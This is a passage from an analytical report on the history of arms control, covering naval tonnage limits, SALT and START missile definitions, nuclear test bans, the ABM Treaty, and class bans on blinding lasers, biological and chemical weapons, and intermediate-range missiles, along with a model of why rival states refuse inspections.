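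Edelman blames the collapse mainly on politics, arguing that arms limits fail when rivals do not settle the disputes that made them arm, and that no treaty in the 1930s could have reconciled Japan's aims in Asia with those of the United States and Britain. Edelman also points out that the United States never built up to the levels the treaty allowed, which undermined the balance of power it was meant to create. Both explanations fit the timing of the collapse, but they do not explain the cruiser race, which began in the 1920s, when relations were still fairly good. That race came from the way the drafters had written the limits.

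The battleship ceiling did well on the four tests. The main parties mostly obeyed it, it stopped growth that was already under way, and it lasted almost 15 years. Its weakness was substitution, above all by naval aviation. The cruiser ceiling did much worse. It encouraged bigger cruisers until the parties limited total cruiser tonnage in 1930, and it then gave Japan a reason to cheat.

### SALT II defined a new missile

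Missiles were harder to limit than battleships because a better missile can look much like the one it replaces, while a battleship's size and guns are a fair guide to its power. SALT II, which President Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in June 1979, committed the United States and the Soviet Union to limit strategic weapons "quantitatively and qualitatively". It allowed each side to test and deploy only one new type of light ICBM.

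Everything then depended on the meaning of "new". Under the agreed statements in the US State Department's treaty text (1979), an ICBM was a new type if it differed from the missiles tested by May 1, 1979 in any of these ways:

- the number of stages
- the type of propellant, liquid or solid, in any stage
- the length, largest diameter, launch weight or throw-weight, by more than 5%

Throw-weight is the weight a missile can deliver, including its warheads, its decoys and the device that aims and releases them. A missile with more throw-weight can carry more warheads or heavier ones.

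The definition replaced the vague idea of improvement with a comparison that the other side could try to make with satellites and radar. It also allowed for design changes during development. Each side could adjust the size and weight of its one new missile during early tests, but the limits then tightened in stages. Over the last twelve of the first 25 launches, or the last twelve before deployment if those came sooner, the missile's length, diameter and weights could not vary by more than 10%. After that, they had to stay within 5% of the values reached.

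SALT II also fixed two faults in SALT I. It cut the permitted increase in a silo's volume from about 50% to 32%, the equivalent of making a silo 15% wider but no deeper. It also included an agreed definition of a "heavy" missile, which the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975) had left unsettled. A missile was heavy if its launch weight or throw-weight exceeded that of the Soviet SS-19, the heaviest light missile already deployed. The United States had objected under SALT I that the SS-19 was too big, but SALT II accepted it as the upper limit for light missiles.

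Another rule limited the number of warheads on each type of missile to the largest number already tested, which for the SS-18 was ten. A country could test the manoeuvre for releasing an eleventh warhead without loading one, so the treaty counted each release manoeuvre as a warhead. The SS-18 was big enough to carry many more than ten, so this ceiling on performance probably did prevent some growth in the Soviet arsenal.

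### Disputes over small differences

The 5% rule soon led to a dispute. The Soviet Union declared the SS-24 as its one new type and then tested another missile, the SS-25. It said that the SS-25 was only a modernized version of the SS-13, a missile from the 1960s. The Reagan administration replied that the throw-weight had grown by far more than 5% and accused Moscow of a violation. The limit was hard to enforce because the two governments did not agree on the throw-weight of the old missile. SALT II had set up an agreed database, but it recorded the number of weapons in each category and not the weight and dimensions of each missile.

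The two sides also disputed the evidence. During a test flight, a missile broadcasts measurements, called telemetry, to its own engineers, and the other side can intercept them. SALT II let each side encrypt its telemetry unless this impeded "verification of compliance". But each side decided for itself which measurements the other needed. The United States accused the Soviet Union of hiding relevant data, and the Soviet Union denied it.

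The treaty never took effect. In January 1980, just after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to delay considering it, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. Both governments said they would respect its main limits anyway, and did so until President Reagan abandoned them in 1986.

Even perfect compliance would not have limited the most important improvement, accuracy, because accuracy was not among the measured features. Both SALT II and START I classed the SS-18 as a single type of missile, even though its power against hardened targets increased sixteenfold.

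### START I measured throw-weight and opened the flight data

START I, from 1991, instead mostly allowed new missiles but limited what they could lift. Under the US State Department's text of the treaty, each side had to reduce the combined throw-weight of its deployed missiles to 3,600 tonnes within seven years. The limit mainly affected the Soviet Union, which had about 6,600 tonnes in 1990, while the United States had about 2,400. The treaty also banned new types of heavy missile and allowed each side only 154 heavy missiles, half the number of SS-18s the Soviet Union had in the late 1980s.

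START I also changed the definition of a new type. According to its annex, *Terms and Their Definitions*, a missile was new if its number of stages or type of propellant changed, or if it differed from earlier types by at least:

- 10% in launch weight, or in the length of the missile or its first stage
- 5% in the diameter of the first stage
- 21% in throw-weight, as an increase, together with a 5% change in the length of the first stage

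Most of these margins were wider than in SALT II because the incentives had changed. Under SALT II, a country wanted its new missile to pass as an old one, but under START I it could gain by calling an old missile new, since a new type got a fresh warhead count. A wider margin made that relabelling harder.

Another rule stopped a country from testing a large missile with one warhead and adding more later. The number of warheads a new missile counted as carrying was 40% of its throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest warhead tested on it, rounded down. A new single-warhead missile that could lift 4,000 kilograms and had flown with a 300-kilogram warhead would count as carrying five, because 1,600 ÷ 300 is about 5.3.

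The *Protocol on ICBM and SLBM Throw-weight* addressed the possibility that a country might test a missile with less than its full load. A new ICBM's official throw-weight had to be at least the maximum weight that, by calculation, it could carry 11,000 kilometres. For existing types, the official figure could not rise by more than 21%. If the two sides disagreed about a figure, the rules favoured the missile's owner, whose declared figure stood until a joint commission settled the matter.

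The larger change was that START I gave each side more evidence about the other's missiles. It required each side to broadcast all telemetry from every test flight and banned encryption and jamming, except in at most 11 tests a year. Each side also had to hand over recordings within 65 days, according to the version of the rules published by the Federation of American Scientists. These data made throw-weight easier to check, because analysts can calculate a rocket stage's mass by dividing its thrust by its acceleration. Inspectors could also examine missiles at special exhibitions to confirm their declared dimensions, which provided the kind of evidence that had been missing in the SS-25 dispute.

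Both sides completed the cuts in 2001, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, so compliance with START I was good. Unlike the cruiser ceiling, the treaty reduced the total as well as limiting each new design. But it shared SALT II's fault of allowing substitution, because better guidance remained legal. The ban on new heavy missiles lasted until the treaty expired in December 2009. Russia then began developing a new heavy missile, the Sarmat.

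Access to flight data did not last long either. New START had no limit on throw-weight, and during the negotiations Russia argued that it should no longer have to share telemetry. The final rules, published by the U.S. government, covered only launches that the testing country chose. Inside Defense reported that the United States stopped providing even these data in 2023, after Russia suspended its participation in the treaty.

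## Treaty bans on testing and development

Engineers do not trust a new missile until they have flown it, or a new type of warhead until they have exploded one. Both kinds of test are hard to hide, so some treaties banned the tests rather than requiring anyone to measure the weapons.

Inspectors have a simpler job under a test ban than under a ceiling on weapon performance, because they only have to establish whether an explosion or a launch took place, not how good the weapon is. Without tests, designers cannot be sure that a large change to any feature of the weapon works. The ban fails if they can hide tests or learn the same things without them.

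### The 1963 ban moved tests underground

Public fear of fallout produced the first test ban. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START, recounts in *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations* that strontium-90 from open-air tests was getting into children's milk. President Kennedy wanted to end all testing, but seismologists could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, and Moscow offered two or three inspections a year while Washington wanted at least seven. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain settled for the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

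The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists how many nuclear tests all countries carried out each year, including the years around each test ban treaty.

| Treaty | Five years before | Year of signing | Five years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban, 1963 | 368 | 50 | 337 |
| Threshold Test Ban, 1974 | 289 | 55 | 273 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1996 | 32 | 3 | 4 |

The 1963 treaty barely reduced testing. "Testing simply went underground", according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control in the Cold War*. The United States carried out about two thirds of its 1,030 tests after 1963, and designers could learn most of what they wanted to know about a warhead's performance from an underground test. France and China never signed the treaty and tested in the atmosphere for years afterward.

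The treaty did stop some work. In 1961 the Soviet Union had exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, and no country has tested anything close to that size since, partly because nobody could contain such an explosion underground. The treaty also ended high-altitude tests, which had shown how a nuclear burst could blind radars.

### The 150-kiloton ceiling of 1974

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed in July 1974, limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit did not apply until March 31, 1976, so both sides had almost 21 months to finish larger tests.

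The treaty did not stop either side from building warheads more powerful than the largest test it allowed. A thermonuclear warhead has two stages, a small fission explosive called the primary and a larger secondary that the primary sets off. Designers could test the primary with a secondary that released only part of its energy, then calculate the full yield. In the 1980s the United States deployed the new W87 and W88 warheads, with yields of roughly 300 and 450 kilotons. The 1988 version of the SS-18 carried warheads more than five times as powerful as the largest legal test.

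Even so, the treaty waited 16 years for ratification, because American officials suspected that some Soviet tests exceeded the limit. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* describes it as stuck in the Senate amid arguments over Soviet cheating. The difficulty lay in turning an earthquake-like signal into a yield. The usual formula is

m = a + b log₁₀ Y

where m is the seismic magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, b is about 0.75, and a depends on the local rock. The cold, hard rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan transmits seismic waves better than the rock under Nevada. If an analyst uses a value of a that is 0.35 too low, a legal test of 150 kilotons looks like one of about 440. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site, which helped to settle the argument. The treaty took effect in December 1990, by which time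 the Soviet Union had carried out its last test.

### Almost all testing stopped in the 1990s

Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1991 and the United States in 1992. France and China continued into 1996, when negotiators in Geneva were finishing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT). The Geneva conference required consensus and did not reach it, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it that September. IPPNW, an international medical campaign against nuclear weapons, recounts this in *30 years later* (2026).

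The CTBT prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The five nuclear powers that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty took this to mean a "zero-yield" standard, which rules out any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small.

The CTBT is not yet in force because it lacks ratification by nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it, including the United States, China and Russia. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Yet only three countries, none of them signatories, have openly tested nuclear weapons since the treaty opened for signature. India and Pakistan each tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017.

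The treaty was only partly responsible for the decline in testing. The number of tests worldwide had already fallen from 156 in 1986–1990 to 32 in 1991–1995, as the Cold War ended and governments declared moratoriums. The treaty probably did more to stop France and China, which both finished a last series of tests in the months before they signed.

### Whether the bans froze warhead design

The CTBT's preamble lists "constraining the development and qualitative improvement of nuclear weapons" among the treaty's aims. There was good reason to expect a test ban to do this, since the great majority of past tests had served to develop weapons or study their effects. The United States has not deployed a warhead with a newly designed nuclear explosive since the W88, which entered service around 1989. Laboratory directors are reluctant to rely on an untested design in a war because if a new primary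 falls slightly short of its expected yield, the secondary may not ignite.

But the weapons laboratories kept learning about warheads. When President Clinton backed the zero-yield standard in 1995, he promised them a large programme to maintain warheads without testing, now called stockpile stewardship. Scientists use data from past tests to calibrate computer models of an exploding warhead. They check the models with subcritical experiments, in which chemical explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. They also use giant lasers to briefly create temperatures and pressures like those in a thermonuclear explosion. Every year the laboratory directors report whether they need a nuclear test to be confident in the arsenal, and they have never asked for one.

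These models are most reliable for designs close to those that scientists have already tested, but some new warheads are still possible. In 2007 the US government chose a design for a "reliable replacement warhead" that its designers expected to certify without a test. Congress stopped the project by refusing to fund it. The W93, now in development for submarine missiles, also relies on explosive designs that the United States tested before 1992.

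The bans covered only the nuclear explosive, so engineers could improve the rest of the weapon. American life-extension programmes, which replace ageing parts in old warheads, have also made the weapons more capable. The refurbished W76, a submarine warhead, has a better fuze. An older fuze detonates at a set height, so a warhead on course to overshoot explodes beyond its target. The new fuze estimates the error during the descent and detonates the warhead sooner, close enough to destroy the target. Hans Kristensen, Matthew McKinzie and Theodore Postol estimated in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2017 that the fuze had roughly tripled the killing power of the American missile force. The B61-12 bomb got a guided tail that makes it much more accurate.

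No treaty banned flight tests, so engineers could use them to show that the fuze and the tail worked. The test bans therefore limited explosive design but not accuracy, even though accuracy mattered more.

Nuclear test bans also restrained countries unequally. The United States has carried out 1,030 tests and China 45, so American scientists have far more data for checking their models. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reported a consensus among specialists that new American tests would prompt other countries to test and give them a chance to catch up. A complete ban on testing can therefore slow the leader down and still preserve its advantage.

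### Nuclear testing in 2026

The moratorium among the major powers is under more strain than at any time since the 1990s. In October 2025 President Trump ordered officials to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that Trump gave the order to the Department of War, although the Department of Energy tests warheads. Some people took the order to mean nuclear explosions and others missile flights, and later statements from the vice president and the defence secretary did not settle the matter. Russia also threatened to resume testing. In August 2026 the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said that "even contemplating such a course is dangerous" (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

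As of November 2026, neither country had announced a nuclear explosion. The main dispute is about secret tests. In 2026 the United States accused China of setting off a nuclear explosion with a yield of about ten tons at Lop Nur, its old test site, in June 2020. It has also accused Russia of very small tests. China and Russia deny the accusations. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Daryl Kimball, who leads the association and campaigns for the treaty, called the seismic evidence about Lop Nur inconclusive and said nobody had independently confirmed the accusations.

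Ten tons is one fifteen-thousandth of the 1974 limit. An explosion that small could not show that a new thermonuclear warhead works, but it might still help experienced designers check a primary, and it is close to the smallest that outsiders can detect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's monitoring network covers the world and works better than its negotiators expected. But the treaty allows short-notice inspections only once it is in force, which it is not, so inspectors cannot visit Lop Nur.

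A country can also weaken the seismic signal of a nuclear test by setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity. On September 30, 2026, the US NNSA (2026), which maintains American warheads, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect low-yield tests. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, linked the experiment to American officials' suspicions that China is muffling its tests this way.

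In May, France, Britain and the United States suggested that the five nuclear-weapon states discuss how to monitor tests of any size. Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns* that Washington was pushing for the two countries to visit each other's nuclear sites. Chinese officials denied a report that Beijing had proposed visits to weapons laboratories. On October 8, the State Department's Christopher Yeaw gave a presentation at the UN that observers called "confrontational," according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). Yeaw argued that the CTBT's monitoring could not verify zero yield. In announcing the event, the United States had called the norm against testing an illusion.

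Judged by the four criteria for a qualitative limit, the CTBT does well on compliance, because even the alleged violations are far smaller than the tests it was meant to stop. It has helped to hold back new explosive designs for 30 years. Its weakness is again substitution, since improved fuzes and guidance have made existing warheads more effective. The 1974 ceiling did much worse, because both countries could keep their tests close to 150 kilotons and still deploy warheads several times as powerful.

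### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty banned development as well

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in May 1972, together with the SALT I freeze on launchers. The treaty limited defences against long-range missiles. Gottemoeller recounts that when American officials first proposed such limits in 1967, Soviet leaders were baffled that anyone would want to restrict a defence. The Americans reasoned that a country would build more missiles if it feared the other side's defences could stop the ones it had.

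The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) let the United States and the Soviet Union each defend two areas with up to 100 interceptors in each, which a 1974 protocol reduced to one area. In Article V, each side promised "not to develop, test, or deploy" defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. The article also banned launchers that could fire several interceptors at once or reload quickly. Each country could still modernize fixed, land-based systems and test them at agreed ranges, where it could have no more than 15 launchers.

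Article V therefore blocked the technologies that could most easily have been expanded into a nationwide defence. Satellites can count interceptors at a fixed site, but mobile launchers would have been much harder to count.

The treaty did not restrict laboratory research, partly because verification depended on satellites, radars and other "national technical means" that could not see into a building. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate in 1972 that the ban on development began when a prototype left the laboratory for field testing. Another reason was that the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and his deputy, David Packard, wanted to keep open the option of a better system later, as Maurer shows in *The Purposes of Arms Control*. Advocates of a complete ban had argued that it would be easier to verify, because any test would be a violation. Laird and Packard accepted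 a greater risk of Soviet cheating so that American work could continue.

The boundary between research and testing suited missile defence because developers must eventually test an interceptor in flight. It would be much harder to draw for AI, since developers can test a model in the same data centre where they trained it.

### The dispute over what counted as testing

In 1983 President Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop defences that included lasers and interceptors in space. Article V seemed to forbid testing them. In October 1985 the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty permitted such tests.

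This "broad reading" came from the State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer. Article II defines an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Sofaer concluded that Article V covered only those components. Agreed Statement D dealt with systems "based on other physical principles", such as lasers, and required the two sides to discuss limits on them. On his reading, the United States could develop and test a laser in space and needed Soviet agreement only to deploy it.

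Defenders of the traditional reading replied that "currently" only introduced examples, and that Article V made no exception for new technology. They argued that Agreed Statement D covered only the fixed, land-based systems that the treaty already allowed. This reading fits the text better. If Article V had exempted new kinds of weapons, its ban on space-based defences would have covered little, since neither country had such defences in 1972. The National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* also describes the treaty as banning futuristic defences, with an exception for research and development on land-based lasers.

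Reagan accepted the broad reading as law but kept to the traditional one in practice after lobbying by Secretary of State George Shultz. Congress then refused to fund tests that went beyond the traditional reading.

The complaints from SDI's supporters are good evidence that the ban mattered, because they would have had little to complain about if laboratory work had been a good substitute for testing. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence*, which defended the broad reading, objected that engineers could not test space-based interceptors under real conditions or run an airborne sensor at full performance. In *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, supporters warned that the traditional reading would turn SDI into an "endless, wasteful" research programme.

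Maurer judges that SDI's most advanced ideas were too immature to justify tests in the 1980s. The treaty and the engineering problems both delayed the programme, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

Large radars take years to build, whereas a country can produce interceptors fairly quickly, so a network of the right radars would give it a head start on a national defence. Article I forbade providing a "base" for such a defence, and the US Department of State's analysis of the treaty treats these radars as a possible one. To guard against this, Article VI allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. A radar there can warn of an attack but is badly placed to guide interceptors deep inside the country.

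In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory. The Soviet Union said it was for tracking objects in space, which the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed. The United States called it a violation, and the two governments argued until 1989, when the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar broke the treaty and the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle it.

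The rule worked because it used the radar's location and direction, which a satellite can photograph, as a proxy for its purpose. American officials knew about the violation before the radar was finished, but they could not force the Soviet Union to stop. Resolving the dispute took a change of leadership in Moscow.

### The United States left when the research was ready

By the late 1990s, many American supporters of missile defence believed the technology was ready for serious testing, and they worried about missiles from countries such as North Korea. The Clinton administration asked Russia to amend the ABM Treaty, and Russia refused. According to Dawn's *The ABM Treaty*, the George W. Bush administration saw Article V's ban on developing and testing as the obstacle to its plans. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal on December 13, 2001, and the United States left the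 treaty in June 2002.

In 2020 an American warship shot down a target built to resemble an intercontinental missile, the kind of sea-based test that Article V had banned.

Apart from Krasnoyarsk, both countries largely complied with the treaty for 30 years. It is less clear how much the treaty constrained them in its first decade, because the Foreign Policy Research Institute describes the American system of the time as hugely expensive and unworkable, and the United States closed its one permitted site in 1976. The ban on testing mattered more later, when engineers had developed technology worth testing.

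The treaty did much worse at its wider purpose. Its signatories predicted in the preamble that limits on defences would help curb the race in offensive weapons, but the number of warheads kept rising through the 1970s and 1980s. Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021), in *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, found no evidence that American restraint led to Soviet restraint. They relied partly on interviews with former officials, many of whom had worked on the programmes in question. The treaty may still have had an effect, because without it both sides might have built more missiles to overwhelm each other's defences.

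The ban kept the most ambitious defences out of field testing for three decades, but the research it permitted made leaving the treaty more attractive, which limited how long the treaty could last. Laird and Packard had wanted to hold back Soviet defences while American engineers made progress, and Maurer argues that the withdrawal fulfilled that plan.

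## Bans on whole classes of weapons, and what successful limits had in common

A class ban forbids its parties from using a weapon and, in most cases, from owning it. That makes it simpler than a ceiling, which lets a country improve a weapon up to some limit, or a test ban, which leaves its laboratories free to work. Inspectors do not have to judge how good a weapon is, and designers have no legal version to improve. Governments have agreed to several such bans since 1970, with very different results.

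### Blinding lasers, 1995

By the early 1990s several armies were developing lasers to damage the eyes of enemy soldiers, and a Chinese company was offering one for sale. In October 1995 governments added a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering. The protocol bans the use and transfer of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. The Pentagon cancelled a rifle-mounted laser that autumn. No army is confirmed to have blinded people with such a weapon in battle, before the ban or since.

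The protocol does not ban developing or building blinding lasers, and it has no inspectors. It also exempts lasers that blind people incidentally while serving another purpose, such as measuring the distance to a target. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, credit the protocol's success partly to this narrow scope. Armies could still use "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily, so they gave up little of military value.

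Scharre and Lamberth also think that a ban on a new weapon is more likely to last if it describes what the weapon is for and avoids technical details. In 1899 governments banned projectiles that spread poison gas, but the wording did not cover the canisters from which Germany released gas in 1915. A limit on laser power would probably not have lasted either, since armed forces now want powerful lasers to shoot down drones. The ban on blinding lasers did not slow the improvement of lasers in general, and governments might well have refused one that did.

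### Biological weapons, 1972

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons in 1969.

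The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. From the early 1970s it hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines and vaccines. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people, some of whom tried to breed plague and anthrax that antibiotics could not treat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed bad meat. Western governments suspected the programme existed but learned its scale only when a senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

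*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that two features of biology made this possible. Germs are microscopic, and a weapons laboratory uses much the same equipment as a vaccine laboratory. Biotechnology is also used in so many industries that inspectors would see many commercial secrets. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials said the protocol would not catch cheats and would expose business secrets and work on defences against germ attacks.

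The convention has 189 members, and Finke notes that none has withdrawn. The United States still accuses Russia and North Korea of violating it, and Russia accuses the United States. Membership is a poor measure of success here, because the convention failed to restrain the country that most wanted the weapons.

### Chemical weapons, 1993

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a strong inspection system. Members declare their stockpiles and relevant factories to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors check them. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the declared stockpiles, which had once totalled about 72,000 tonnes.

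States accepted intrusive inspections partly because chemical weapons had a small role in most armed forces. Inspectors who visited a nerve gas depot learned little about tanks or aircraft. The risk to trade secrets was greater, and Vaynman and Volpe describe how chemical companies pressed for rules to protect them.

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose, so it covers any poison intended for use as a weapon. But members have to declare only the chemicals on the convention's lists, and inspectors routinely check only for those. Soviet chemists had secretly developed a family of nerve agents, now known as Novichoks, that were not on the original lists, so declarations and routine inspections did not cover them, even though they were illegal as weapons from the start. In March 2018 someone used one to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English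 city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it.

Chemists can alter a molecule faster than member states can amend the treaty's lists. Members added Novichoks to the lists in 2019. The next year, the OPCW found that the poison used on the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny resembled the newly listed agents but was not one of them.

Syria joined the chemical weapons ban in 2013 and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but international investigators found that it used the nerve agent sarin again in 2017. Scharre and Lamberth argue that fear of retaliation in kind restrains governments more than law does, and that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, had no such fear when he gassed his own people. Germany likewise used poison gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against a power that could retaliate with gas.

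### Intermediate-range missiles, 1987

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. According to Woolf, few people had expected the Soviet Union to give up its SS-20s, modern missiles with three warheads each. The United States at first sought equal limits and did not propose complete elimination until 1981. The two countries destroyed 846 American missiles and more than 1,700 Soviet ones. Inspectors visited bases and storage sites and permanently monitored the gates of one missile plant in each country.

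The ban limited quality as well as quantity, because it ended flight tests of these missiles and stopped engineers from developing better ones. But it covered only land-based missiles. Both countries could still put cruise missiles with the same range on ships and aircraft, and long-range missiles could reach the same targets.

The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had planned. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. The treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. American intelligence later said that Russia had tested the missile to long range from a fixed launcher, then to less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one, and that together these tests let it develop a mobile missile with a banned range. Russia denied this and said the missile could not fly 500 kilometres.

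Another problem was that China had never joined the treaty and had built hundreds of missiles in the banned range. The United States left the treaty in August 2019 and tested a previously banned missile within three weeks.

### The precedents compared

The table lists these four bans alongside the earlier ceilings and test bans. Its last column shows the results of the four tests in order: whether the parties complied, whether the limited feature stopped advancing, whether other routes to the same power stayed closed, and whether the limit lasted.

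| Limit | Who could see a violation | How much the parties wanted what it limited | How they evaded it or made up the loss | How long it held | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship size, 1922 | Spies and newspapers | Very much | Aircraft carriers, some understated weights | Almost 15 years | Mostly, yes, partly, yes |
| Cruiser size, 1922 | Spies, but only large violations | Much | More cruisers at the maximum size, false weights | Almost 15 years | Partly, no, no, yes |
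| Tests in the air, in space and under water, 1963 | Anyone who could detect fallout | Little, once they could test underground | Underground tests | 63 years so far | Yes, yes, no, yes |
| Missile defences, 1972 | Satellites and radars | Little at first, much more in Washington by 2001 | One illegal radar, laboratory research | 30 years | Mostly, mostly, partly, yes |
| Missile launchers (SALT I), 1972 | Satellites | Much | Several warheads per missile, better accuracy | 5 years, then informally | Yes, yes, no, partly |
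| Biological weapons, 1972 | Almost nobody | Little in Washington, much in Moscow | Secret work in civilian laboratories | In force for 51 years | No, no, no, on paper |
| Tests above 150 kilotons, 1974 | Seismologists, roughly | Little | Tests at reduced yield | Until testing ended | Mostly, no, no, yes |
| New types of missile (SALT II), 1979 | Satellites and radars, despite encryption | Much | A disputed "modernized" missile, better accuracy | 7 years, never in force | Disputed, partly, no, partly |
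| Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | Inspectors until 2001, then satellites | Much, but less in Moscow after 1985 | Missiles on ships and aircraft, later a banned missile | 31 years | At first, yes, partly, yes |
| Missile throw-weight (START I), 1991 | Inspectors, satellites and shared flight data | Less as the Cold War ended | Better accuracy | 15 years | Yes, yes, partly, yes |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Inspectors | Little, for most members | Unlisted poisons, open use by Syria | 29 years so far | Mostly, mostly, partly, yes |
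| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Victims and their doctors | Little | Legal dazzlers | 31 years so far | Yes, yes, yes, yes |
| All nuclear explosions, 1996 | Seismic stations, except for the smallest | Less in Washington, which had the most test data | Computer models, better fuzes and guidance | 30 years, never in force | Mostly, mostly, partly, yes |

Only the ban on blinding lasers passes all four tests, and few armies badly wanted those weapons. Dazzlers also replaced much of their military value without causing the permanent injury that the ban was meant to prevent.

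Among weapons that governments valued highly, limits worked best on battleships, intermediate-range missiles and throw-weight. In each case a few countries owned nearly all the weapons, which were large and slow to build in quantity. Each limit also had a definition that both sides could apply to a particular ship or missile. Each still left countries at least one other way to gain the same power.

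How long a limit lasted is weaker evidence of its success than it seems. The parties could easily work around several of the longest-lasting limits in the table, such as the ban on open-air tests, so they had little reason to leave.

### Why rivals refuse inspections

Arms races are expensive, so two rivals should often both gain by agreeing to build less, yet they seldom do. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. A country could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that countries refuse because inspectors learn too much. For example, an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack it.

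An agreement must therefore meet two requirements. Monitoring must be good enough to make cheating a bad bet, and it must not reveal so much that the inspecting country would do better by exploiting what it learns. Coe and Vaynman turn this into a model in which one country can try to arm secretly in each period. Leaving out their discount on future gains, the country has no reason to cheat if

[p + d(1 − p)] × S ≥ p × G − k

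Here p is the chance that the secret effort succeeds within the period, and d is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the agreement's total value to the two sides, which is the most the cheat can lose. G is the cheat's gain from succeeding compared with being caught, and k is the cost of trying.

Suppose that S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. If a secret programme has a 10% chance of success in each period, the right-hand side is 4, and the agreement works as long as the other side would detect at least a third of attempts. If the programme moves twice as fast, with a 20% chance of success in each period, the right-hand side rises to 9 and the other side must detect 88% of attempts, which makes monitoring far harder.

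Suppose the inspected country can safely accept only enough openness to reveal 60% of attempts. The two countries can then limit the slower weapon but not the faster one, even though limiting either weapon would benefit both countries.

### Testing the explanation on the cases

Coe and Vaynman's account fits the years between the world wars well. The great powers limited their navies but not their armies or air forces. Britain's navy saw no need for inspections to count battleships, because it expected to hear of any that a rival started. Aircraft and armies were harder to monitor, because factories that made civilian planes could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly. France wanted inspections, but British ministers feared that inspectors would discover what the head of the navy called the "bareness of the cupboard", Britain's shortage of military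 supplies.

This also helps explain the INF Treaty. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later realised they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology. The second round produced a narrower plan, in which inspectors would watch one missile plant with a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of legal ones.

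Iraq had suspended its programmes to build nuclear, biological and chemical weapons by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Drawing on captured recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings, Coe and Vaynman argue that he did so because he feared for his regime's survival. The inspectors wanted access to the presidential palaces and to the security office that guarded him. Meanwhile, the United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

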